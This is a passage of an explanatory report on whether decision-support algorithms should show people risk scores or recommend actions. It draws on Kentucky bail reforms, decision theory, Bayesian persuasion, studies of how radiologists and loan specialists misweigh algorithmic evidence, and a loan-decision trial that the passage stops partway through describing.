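# Information or Recommendations: How Algorithms Should Support Human Decisions

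## What counts as information and what counts as a recommendation

Algorithmic decision support is software that helps a person make a decision but leaves the final choice to them. Judges use it when setting bail, doctors when choosing treatments, and loan officers when approving or rejecting applicants. The software can give information about the case, such as how likely a borrower is to default, or it can recommend an action, such as rejecting the loan. Researchers in economics, medicine, human-computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have compared these two designs. People can decide differently depending on the design, even when both use the same data and statistical model.

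Bail decisions show the difference. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge could have let him await trial at home without paying, but set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, as McKay recounts in *Who decides?* (2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and protect the public in the meantime, so a judge has to forecast whether a defendant will miss the hearing or commit a new crime.

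*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) orders four ways of making that decision from least to most reliant on the algorithm. In the first, the judge has no algorithm, hears about the alleged offence and the defendant's record, and decides within minutes.

In the prediction-only setting, the judge also hears an estimate of risk. Kentucky worked this way in the spring of 2011. A court officer filled in a table that gave 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, and 2 each for having no settled local address, earlier misdemeanour convictions, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Other entries brought the maximum to 24. The officer could then tell the judge over the phone whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). A defendant with only these four entries has 13 points and counts as moderate. One past failure to appear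 on a criminal traffic charge adds a point and makes the same defendant high risk.

In the prediction-plus-recommendation setting, the judge hears a proposed action along with the prediction. Kentucky adopted this approach in June 2011, when a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and gave no recommendation for high-risk cases. A judge could overrule the recommendation with a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Under an automatic rule, every defendant with a total score below 14 would be released without money bail, and the judge would have no say.

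*Decision information* is output that describes the case without naming an action, such as facts, measurements, a summary, or a *risk score*, which is the estimated probability of a bad outcome. A *recommendation* is output that names the action the person should take. The *designer* is whoever chooses what the algorithm shows. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) built two displays for teams who treat badly injured children and must decide quickly whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display brought together the relevant patient information, and the other added recommendations to it.

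Most research on algorithms and human decisions does not isolate the difference between providing information and making recommendations. As Albright points out, studies of whether algorithms outperform judges compare no algorithm with an automatic rule, and studies of what happens when a court adopts an algorithm compare no algorithm with one that provides information or recommendations, usually without distinguishing between the two.

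The two middle settings differ because a recommendation requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which a prediction doesn't provide. Albright calls the recommendation a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions, and Kentucky could have chosen very different mappings. The law recommended leniency for defendants in the low or moderate range, which covered about 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously set lenient bail in 32%. To match their existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only below 4 points, but it set the cut-off at 14. With the same points table, a cut-off of 2 would have pushed judges towards harsher decisions. The recommendation followed mechanically from a risk level that judges could already hear, so it gave them no information about a defendant that they couldn't already get. Albright nevertheless estimates that it raised lenient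 decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases.

Crocoll and Coury drew this distinction in the title of a 1990 human factors paper, *Status or Recommendation*, where "status" is roughly what this report calls decision information. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In Kentucky, the officer's interview belongs to acquisition, the points total to analysis, and the advice to release without money bail to decision selection. Decision information therefore automates the first two stages, while a recommendation extends into the third. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging any such design first by its effect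 on human performance, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

### From a probability to an action

Choosing an action based on a probability requires a rule. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) sets out the standard rule for choosing between a safe option and a risky one. For the judge, detention is the safe option and release is the risky one.

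The judge can make two mistakes. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble is needless caution, and it costs c_I. Releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime is a harmful risk, and it costs c_II. Correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability of the bad outcome. Release has an expected cost of p × c_II, since it is a mistake only if the bad outcome occurs, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Release is therefore at least as good as detention when

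p × c_II ≤ (1 − p) × c_I.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (c_I + c_II) ≤ c_I, and so

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II).

Suppose a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, so c_I = 1 and c_II = 3. The cut-off is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

| Probability of harm | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of detention | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | release |
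| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | either |
| 40% | 1.20 | 0.60 | detain |

The cut-off depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other. If they are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and if harm by a released defendant is nine times as bad as needless detention, it falls to 10%. A defendant with a 20% risk should go home if the ratio is three and stay in jail if it is nine. Data about defendants cannot settle which ratio is right. Every recommendation implies a ratio, even if the designer never wrote one down.

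A judge may also act on a different ratio from the one that is best for the public. McKay notes that only lenient mistakes come to light, because people can see that a released defendant committed a crime but cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who for this reason counts only a quarter of the harm of a needless detention would weigh 0.25 against 3 and detain everyone whose risk is above about 8%. A designer who knows this has a motive to recommend an action rather than supply a number. Kentucky's legislature, which wanted fewer people in jail, had roughly that motive.

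### Scores that imply an action

Once people know the cut-off, a score is hard to tell apart from a recommendation. In a court where everyone accepts 25% as the cut-off, a judge who sees a score of 40% has in effect seen a recommendation to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly describe how a doctor may read a high risk score as advice to order a test. They count both what a designer explicitly recommends and what people can derive from a score as recommendations.

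Coloured bands make a display more like a recommendation. They are a form of *coarsening*, or replacing a detailed score with a few categories. A red band that begins exactly at the cut-off shows little more than which side of it the case falls on. Kentucky's three risk levels were also coarse. Albright observes that a level ranks defendants without giving a probability, so before the June 2011 law, a judge who heard "moderate" could not tell whether the risk exceeded a 25% limit. After the law, the same word pointed to one specific action. Whether a label works as a recommendation thus depends partly on what its reader knows about it.

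Designs that avoid telling anyone what to do can have a similar effect. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built prototypes for doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one, the doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the patient's predicted risk of needing a further drug under that plan, along with how often similar patients received it. The screen doesn't name a best plan, but a doctor who finds that nearly all similar patients received the same one may well treat that as a recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues object more generally to the usual research picture, in which software issues one recommendation and the user accepts or rejects it. They prefer to treat an interface as a collection of separate pieces of information, each with its own influence on how the user reasons. Many real systems mix information and recommendations,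 so it makes more sense to classify each element of a display than the display as a whole.

American regulators have had trouble with the same boundary. Under a 2016 law, certain software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, which disqualified the software from that exemption. The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance in January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which no longer contains that statement, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA will also now refrain from enforcing its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation,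 provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

One way to classify a doubtful output is to imagine two people who agree on the facts but disagree about how bad each outcome would be. The output is a recommendation if one of them would have to overrule it to act as they see fit, and information otherwise. By this standard, "40%" on a plain screen is information, but "40%" in red, in a hospital whose written protocol requires a test above 25%, is a recommendation to test.

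### How people use the output

The cost-based cut-off applies to the person's own final probability, which can be wrong for several reasons. One is that the score may be inaccurate. A score is *calibrated* when it matches what happens, so that of every 100 defendants who score 20%, 20 miss court or commit a new crime. If 35 of them do, a judge who accepts the score and correctly applies the 25% cut-off will release people whom the rule would detain at their actual 35% risk.

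The person may also have *private information*, meaning knowledge about the case that the algorithm lacks. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, the judge and the algorithm both have the defendant's sentencing history, but only the judge hears the defendant answer questions in court. The algorithm has the advantage of a large database of past defendants. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) are concerned that a recommended action alone may not let people use their private information. The value of that information varies, however. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

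*Over-reliance* is following the algorithm when it is wrong, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour because the software marked the scan as clear. *Under-response* is changing one's judgment less than the output warrants. For example, a doctor might put a patient's risk at 10%, see a calibrated score of 50% that already accounts for everything she knows, and move only to 15%. If the cut-off is 25%, she makes the same decision as she would have without the score.

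### Why the design matters

*Complementarity* means that a human and an algorithm together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares two tasks that one research team tested with the same interface and equally accurate algorithms. In identifying birds from images, people alone got 81% right, the algorithm 73%, and people with the algorithm 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the algorithm 73%, and people with the algorithm 69%. The algorithm raised people's accuracy on the reviews by 14 points, but they would have done better to let it decide.

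The hotel pattern is closer to the average result. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people chose among fixed options, the loss was 0.27. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the algorithm, but they could not test this with their data.

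The better of the human or the AI alone is a demanding benchmark. Where law or ethics requires a human to decide, the relevant figure is the gain over unaided humans. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also bears only indirectly on the choice between information and recommendations, because it did not compare outputs that name an action with outputs that only describe the case. In most of the decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision and the person then had the last word, so the loss of 0.27 largely reflects the effect of recommendations. Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average.

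The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find the papers, extract the numbers and update the results as new work appears. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate uses only the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results were better where people and AI divided the work between them, and the gain over people alone was larger where the AI gave an explanation. These are associations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues call them exploratory.

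Experiments that keep the task the same and change only the output give a more direct answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for physicians who saw a list of options to avoid. Both displays concern actions, but the list leaves physicians far more options to choose from. Neither group differed significantly from physicians without AI, so the evidence that the recommendation beat the list is stronger than the evidence that it helped at all. Over-reliance doesn't explain the gap, because the recommended treatments were often poor. Physicians who followed all of them would have done badly, and those in the experiment seem to have rejected many of the bad ones.

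## What a recommendation leaves out

The simplest case is a user who makes no mistakes. She knows how the software produces its output, revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence), and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Real users fall short of this benchmark, but it isolates the effect of information. She never misreads the output, so any difference in the quality of her decisions between two designs comes from the information they give her.

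### Why a full score never hurts her

Software that recommends release whenever a defendant's risk is at most 25% reduces a risk score to two categories. A judge who sees the score and knows the cut-off can work out the recommendation, so she can still make any decision she would have made with the recommendation alone, including overruling it. The score therefore never leaves her worse off, and it leaves her better off whenever two defendants in the same category call for different decisions. This holds even if she has private information, since she has it either way.

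Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) founded the general theory behind this. An experiment is any source of evidence whose results depend on the truth with known probabilities, so risk scores and recommendations are both experiments. Blackwell proved that experiment A is at least as good as experiment B for every decision maker, whatever her options and however she weighs the outcomes, exactly when someone could produce B's results from A's alone. One way to do that is to merge some of A's results. Another is to add random noise, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the weaker signal as a noisier version of the stronger one. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the theory to experiments with infinitely many possible results, such as a score that can take any value between 0 and 1.

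The words "every decision maker" matter. Suppose a third of defendants have a risk of 5%, a third 20% and a third 60%. A lenient judge weighs a harmful release against a needless detention at three to one, so her cut-off is 25%. A strict judge weighs them at nine to one, so his is 10%. If a needless detention costs 1, their average costs per defendant are:

| What the judge sees | Lenient judge (25%) | Strict judge (10%) |
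|---|---|---|
| The full score | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| "Release" up to 25%, otherwise "detain" | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| "Release" up to 10%, otherwise "detain" | 0.45 | 0.55 |

When the 25% recommendation is "release", the strict judge knows only that the defendant belongs to a group whose risk averages 12.5%. That is over his limit, so he detains the whole group, including people at 5%. The lenient judge makes a similar mistake with the 10% recommendation. The "detain" group averages 40%, so she detains everyone in it, including people at 20%. Both judges would have released these lower-risk people if they had seen their individual risks.

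Neither recommendation is better for both judges, so Blackwell's ordering does not rank them. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), who ask how to value competing prediction algorithms, point out that Blackwell's approach puts no restriction on preferences. As a result, it leaves many pairs of algorithms unranked.

The same numbers show why the theorem's converse also holds. Each way of using an output produces a pair of error rates: the share of harmless defendants the judge detains and the share of harmful ones she releases. Detaining only defendants scored 60% gives 19% and 29%. Also detaining those scored 20% gives 56% and 6%. A judge with the full score can achieve either pair, but each recommendation allows only one. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* likewise evaluates an experiment by the whole set of risks a decision maker can achieve with it. If one output's set contains another's,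 no judge does worse with the first output. If the second output allows a pair outside the first set, a straight line separates that pair from the set, because judges can mix strategies at random, which leaves the set without dents. The line's slope corresponds to a relative weight on the two errors, and a judge who weighs them that way would prefer the second output.

### When naming an action loses nothing

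Information design, the part of economics that studies how to influence people by choosing what they learn, has a result that looks like the opposite. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who commits to a rule for producing messages and a receiver who sees the message and then acts. It proves that anything the sender can achieve with any set of messages, he can also achieve with messages that each recommend one action, which the receiver always takes.

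Any display, however detailed, can be reduced to a recommendation without changing the receiver's decisions. Every message that leads her to release can be replaced with the single word "release", and every message that leads her to detain with "detain". Release was her best choice after each of the messages that "release" replaces, so it is still her best choice when she knows only that one of them would have appeared. The same reasoning applies to "detain". Bergemann and Morris (2019) explain in *Information Design* that since any message leads to some action, "we might as well label messages by the actions to which they give rise". For a choice between two actions, two messages are enough. The argument holds even when the sender's aims differ from the receiver's, as with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

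The example of the two judges above shows how this fits with Blackwell's theorem. The lenient judge loses only from the 10% recommendation, and the strict judge only from the 25% recommendation. Blackwell's ordering requires an output to be better for all possible users, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender fits his messages to one user, whose preferences and beliefs he knows.

Their replacement step depends on that knowledge, because the sender has to know which action each message leads to. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) distinguishes two things a receiver may know and a sender may not. These are her own preferences, such as how bad a judge thinks a needless detention is, and something about the state of the world. Suppose a judge who sees a score of 20% releases the defendants who answer her questions convincingly and detains the rest. Replacing "20%" with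 a single recommendation would change some of her decisions, because her response to that score depends on the defendant's answers.

Bergemann and Morris describe two ways around this. A designer who cannot observe the user's private information can send a list with one recommendation for each thing the user might know, such as "release if the answers are convincing, otherwise detain." A designer who can ask the user first can recommend a single action. A doctor might enter what she found on examination and then receive a recommendation that takes it into account. If she and the designer want the same outcome, she has no reason to misreport. Asking the user works only for knowledge that can be entered in a form the software accepts, and a judge's impression of a defendant may not qualify.

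Kamenica and Gentzkow write that their result still holds when the receiver has private information. Their method for finding the sender's best signal does carry over, but one recommended action per message is not always enough. Each message may need to be a list of the kind Bergemann and Morris describe.

### A judge and an algorithm with separate evidence

McLaughlin and Spiess use an example simple enough to solve by hand. The judge has a signal H, which represents what she learns in the courtroom, and the algorithm has a signal M, which represents what it extracts from past cases. Each signal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither helps predict the other. A release has a bad outcome whenever H + M is at least 1.

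Each signal is a calibrated risk score on its own. A defendant with M = 0.7 turns out badly if H is at least 0.3, which happens 70% of the time. The same holds with H and M exchanged. Suppose each of the two mistakes carries a loss of 1, so that the judge's cut-off is a risk of 50%.

With no algorithm, she estimates the risk as H and releases when H ≤ 1/2. Her chance of error is H below 1/2 and 1 − H above it. As H goes from 0 to 1, this chance rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0, so it averages 1/4. An algorithm that decided alone would have the same average chance of error, since the two signals are symmetric.

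Now the software recommends release when M ≤ 1/2 and detention otherwise. Suppose the judge sees "release". She knows that M lies somewhere between 0 and 1/2, so the outcome cannot be bad if H is below 1/2. For higher values,

P(bad) = (M's chance of lying between 1 − H and 1/2, given M ≤ 1/2) = 2H − 1.

If she sees "release", the risk is at most 50% when H ≤ 3/4, so she releases in those cases. If she sees "detain", M lies between 1/2 and 1 and the risk is 2H for H up to 1/2, so she releases only when H ≤ 1/4. Her expected loss falls to 1/8.

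She overrules the recommendation in a quarter of all cases: when she sees "release" and H is above 3/4, and when she sees "detain" and H is at most 1/4. Three quarters of these overrides are right. If she had always followed the recommendation, the loss would have been 1/4, the same as for the algorithm alone, so her overrides halve the errors, unlike those of most bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. The benchmark judge succeeds because she overrules only when her own evidence outweighs what she can infer from the recommendation.

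If she sees M in full, she releases when H + M is below 1 and never errs. Between the yes-or-no recommendation and the full number lie finer sets of categories:

| What the judge sees of M | She releases when | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H ≤ 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two halves | H ≤ 3/4 (low M) or 1/4 (high M) | 1/8 |
| Three thirds | H ≤ 5/6, 1/2 or 1/6, from low M to high | 1/12 |
| n equal categories | H ≤ 1 minus the midpoint of M's category | 1/(4n) |
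| M itself | H < 1 − M | 0 |

The judge can err only when 1 − H, the value of M that separates a good outcome from a bad one, falls inside the category she sees. This happens with probability 1/n. Her chance of error then runs from 0 when 1 − H is at the edge of the category to 1/2 when it is in the middle, and averages 1/4. Multiplying 1/n by 1/4 gives the formula 1/(4n). Most of the gain from more detail comes early, with two categories removing half of the unaided loss and ten removing 90%.

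In this example, the right advice for every possible H is "release if H is below 1 − M, otherwise detain". A judge who sees this rule with the number filled in can subtract that number from 1 to recover M. The only set of recommendations that serves her perfectly therefore gives her the same information as the full score, so a designer who cannot see H gains nothing by translating the score into actions.

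### The best advice is not the best decision

McLaughlin and Spiess show that when a user has evidence of her own, it is generally a mistake for a yes-or-no recommendation to match what the algorithm would do if it decided alone. The best cut-offs for the recommendation and for an automatic decision are both 1/2 when the two kinds of error are equally bad, but they differ whenever one error is worse than the other.

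Suppose a harmful release costs 3 and a needless detention costs 1. An algorithm deciding alone would release when M ≤ 1/4, by the rule c_I / (c_I + c_II). When it only makes a recommendation, the best cut-off stays at 1/2 however unequal the costs are, because the judge already accounts for them when she decides how much H she will tolerate. She now releases up to H = 5/8 when she sees "release" and up to 1/8 when she sees "detain", instead of the 3/4 and 1/4 that apply when the costs are equal. She doesn't know M, and a one-word recommendation narrows it down most, on average, when it splits the range in half. If the algorithm uses 1/4 as its cut-off, "detain" covers three quarters of the range and she learns little from it.

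The gap is easy to calculate, and so is its reversal when the judge simply obeys:

| Recommendation cut-off on M | Loss if she weighs it against H | Loss if she always obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (the algorithm's own decision) | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1/2 (the best advice) | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The cut-off that works best as advice therefore leads to worse decisions when judges follow the recommendation automatically. A defendant with M = 0.4 has a 40% risk as far as the algorithm can measure it, well above the 25% limit, yet the best recommendation is "release". That is safe only because the judge will detain anyone whose H is above 5/8. Before choosing the cut-off, a designer has to know whether judges will weigh the recommendation or follow it automatically. If a court's judges sometimes do one and sometimes the other, no single cut-off suits both.

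The exact value of 1/2 comes from the uniform signals. With other distributions the best recommendation cut-off changes, and McLaughlin and Spiess show in general only that it need not equal the decision cut-off. They compare this to a result in statistics by Andrews and Shapiro, who found that the best numbers to report to people with varying beliefs or private information differ from the best decision a statistician could make.

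A simulated hiring experiment provides evidence that the distinction matters for real people. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked online participants to make 25 hiring decisions each and randomly varied which recommendation algorithm they got. People did better with recommendations that complemented what they knew than with recommendations optimised for the hiring decision itself. The most effective recommendations came from an algorithm that assumed people comply selectively, changing their minds only when they are uncertain. Participants who used it achieved complementarity, meaning they outperformed both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone. Because the experiment covered only one task with hypothetical hires, it shows that such a gain is possible but not how common it would be in real hiring.

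The theory in the same paper doesn't assume a rational user. It splits the value of a recommendation rule into the result of carrying out every recommendation, plus the gain or loss when people deviate. A designer who wants to improve the second part needs data on where people go wrong. Predicting who will be a good worker is not enough, because a correct recommendation adds no value when the manager would have been right anyway. If managers are more likely to comply where they decide badly on their own, the algorithm should concentrate on learning from their mistakes.

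### What the benchmark assumes

The example understates how much the rational judge must work out. When H is 0.9 and she sees "release", she must infer a range for M, combine it with H, and arrive at a risk of 80%. This requires her to know the cut-off and how M is distributed below it. Kamenica's survey deals throughout with people who understand how the information is generated and use Bayes' rule to interpret it.

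Both theoretical results assume that people update correctly. Blackwell's argument shows that a user with the full score *can* do at least as well as one with the recommendation, but people make systematic errors with probabilities, and the extra detail can lead them to worse decisions. The information-design result is also weaker when the receiver's inferences are biased. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) notes that messages naming an action need not be sufficient in that case, although it proves that they are for the particular bias it studies, which varies with the signal. The merging step can fail because someone who would release after either of two detailed messages may not release after the merged one, if her errors in reading them don't average out.

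The benchmark treats attention as costless, and Bergemann and Morris list a zero cost of using information among the assumptions behind their approach. In the two-signal example with equal costs, seeing the full value of M instead of a yes-or-no recommendation is worth 1/8 of the cost of a mistake. If reading the number and weighing it against H costs a judge more than that, the judge would be better off with the recommendation. Ten categories come within 1/40 of the full score, so even a small cost of attention could justify rounding the score.

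Finally, the user and the designer have to want the same thing, because more information makes a judge better at pursuing her own goal, even if the designer doesn't share it.

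## Full scores or yes-or-no signals

A decision-maker who updates her beliefs correctly never does worse with a full score than with a yes-or-no signal based on it. But most people don't update correctly, so a cruder signal can lead them to better decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that loan specialists did better when they learned only whether an applicant's score was above 50% than when they saw the score itself. But Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that members of the public who checked facts did equally well with the full score and with a version that took only three values.

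### How people misjudge a score

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a radiologist thinks, from her reading of a scan, that a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 0.43. An algorithm with separate evidence puts the chance at 80%, which is odds of 4. If half of all such patients have pneumonia, the starting odds are 1, so the correct combined odds are the product of the two, 1.71, or a probability of 63%.

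Economists often model mistakes in this calculation by raising each term to a power:

combined odds = (own odds)^c × (algorithm's odds)^b.

Under Bayes' rule both powers are 1. If b is below 1, the person gives the algorithm's evidence too little weight, which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky call AI neglect. If c is above 1, she is overconfident and treats her own evidence as stronger than it is. Either mistake produces under-response. The August 2026 version of their paper compares the weights of professional radiologists in an earlier experiment with those of their own fact-checkers. Applied to the pneumonia case, the weights give:

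| Whose weights | On own evidence (c) | On the algorithm (b) | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 44% |

Both groups end up on the wrong side of 50%, but for different reasons. The radiologists almost ignored the algorithm. The fact-checkers gave it nearly the right weight but let their own opinions overwhelm it. Better information about the algorithm's accuracy might help the radiologists, but it would do little for the fact-checkers, who need to learn how often they are wrong.

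A third error is *correlation neglect*, or treating the algorithm's evidence as independent of one's own when the two overlap. Suppose the radiologist and the algorithm both arrive at 80% from the same shadow on the same X-ray. The algorithm's score adds no information, so she should stay at 80%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds of 4 by the algorithm's odds of 4 and gets 16, or 94%. Correlation neglect also causes errors when the two disagree, because if the algorithm has already taken her evidence into account, multiplying her odds into the score counts that evidence twice.

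*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found both AI neglect and correlation neglect in radiologists. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI lacked. Contextual information improved their diagnoses. In the paper's November 2025 revision, the AI's predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, whereas an earlier abstract reported only that the predictions did not raise quality uniformly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these two kinds of neglect, a hospital should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

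That conclusion takes the display as given. The radiologists saw predictions, and nobody tested whether they would have done better with a cruder signal.

### When overlapping evidence makes help harmful

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out how much correlation neglect increases error. In their model, a human estimates a number, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital, and the loss is the squared error. The human and the AI each have some of the many small clues available, all of equal quality, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has.

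The strength of each party's evidence is its precision, the reciprocal of its variance. Write τ_0 for what anyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the human's clues and τ_A for the AI's. The expected loss is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) for the human alone and 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone. A human who sees the AI's estimate and wrongly treats it as independent has the expected loss

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

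The first term is what she would achieve if the evidence really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is 0. Suppose τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and the human already has two thirds of the AI's clues:

| Strength of the AI (τ_A) | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, ignoring overlap | Human with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
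| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The weak AI makes her slightly worse, although a rational user would gain from the information in its estimate. Blackwell's guarantee that extra information can't hurt doesn't hold here because she misunderstands how the two sources are related. When the AI is as strong as she is, combining their estimates works better than using either alone. At 1.5, the AI has all her clues and half as many more. She does best to copy it, because her own input raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.45.

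Amin and colleagues derive the general boundaries. If the overlap is below one half, help from any AI, however weak, lowers the loss. Above one half, the AI helps only if τ_A exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.67 in this example. Once the overlap passes a higher limit, 0.75 with these numbers, the human with the AI never beats both the human alone and the AI alone. They also conclude that a strong enough AI will always do better by itself, but only as long as people keep making the same mistake. These results are theoretical and cover one bias and one kind of loss. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real tasks to future work.

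Designers may not know the overlap either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a rule for combining the two sources in yes-or-no decisions. The rule overrides the choice the human would have made alone only when doing so helps under every plausible relation between human and AI errors.

### How merging scores can help a biased reader

Withholding the AI is one response to these errors. Dreyfuss and Hoong propose changing what it shows. Consider a loan specialist who should approve any applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The AI has already used everything in the application, so the right probability is simply its score. She doesn't realise this, and multiplies the score's odds by her own. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so an applicant "above 50%" has a 75% chance of repaying on average. Two applicants show what happens when she sees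 only that message:

| Her own estimate | AI score | Right decision | Her conclusion from the full score | Her conclusion from "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | approve | 45%, so she denies | 67%, so she approves |
| 20% | 95% | approve | 83%, so she approves | 43%, so she denies |

The 55% score is too weak to overcome her doubts about the first applicant. The message "above 50%" groups that applicant with much stronger ones, which makes the evidence look better than it is and leads her to the right decision. The same message doesn't change her mind about the second applicant, though a score of 95% would have, so she makes the wrong decision. With this signal, she follows the AI whenever her own estimate is between 25% and 75%, and ignores it otherwise.

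Merging scores therefore helps with borderline scores and hurts with extreme ones. Which effect is larger depends on how many cases of each kind there are and how biased the reader is. Dreyfuss and Hoong make the same point and treat the choice between the two displays as an empirical question.

They prove two results. Suppose the designer knows the user's own estimate, and the user reads a merged message as some average of how she would have read the scores in it. Then a yes-or-no signal with the right cut-off always beats the full score for a biased user. This holds for nearly any bias, including over-reliance, as long as higher scores never make her less willing to approve. If the designer does not know her estimate, the best single cut-off is close to the point at which the AI would switch decisions if it acted alone. This second result requires that moving the cut-off a little barely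 changes how many people follow the signal, and that those who follow it resemble everyone else.

These conditions fail in McLaughlin and Spiess's bail example, where the best advice to the judge used a different cut-off from the algorithm's own decision. The judge had evidence of her own, and each move of the cut-off changed which defendants she was willing to release. Where the human knows nothing that the AI lacks, one of the two conditions always holds, because the right decision is then the same for everyone with a given score.

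Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, asks when merging results into categories can completely remove the harm of a bias. In his example, a hospital reports a test result to a patient who tends to fear the worst. The hospital can achieve the best outcome only if its categories are "safe", so that the patient acts well on each one despite the bias, and "lossless", so that merging removes no information that matters for the decision. In the loan example, "above 50%" is lossless but not safe, because the specialist still denies the second applicant. Braghieri also shows that biases are hardest to fix this way in decisions where information is worth most to a rational person.

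A designer could instead exaggerate, and show 70% when the score is 55%. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, report a benefit of this general kind, with people's own probability judgments becoming better calibrated when the AI's scores are miscalibrated. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that the effect may wear off as people learn that the scores are wrong. The signal "above 50%" is true, so it doesn't have this drawback.

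### The loan trial

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea in October and November 2024 on 149 American loan specialists, who had worked in lending for 12 years on average. Most came through job postings on LinkedIn and Indeed, and about a quarter through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They judged real past applications to the lender Home Credit. Each application gave the loan's size and yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three outside credit scores. The researchers knew who had repaid on time, and they paid the specialists 10 cents for each correct decision.

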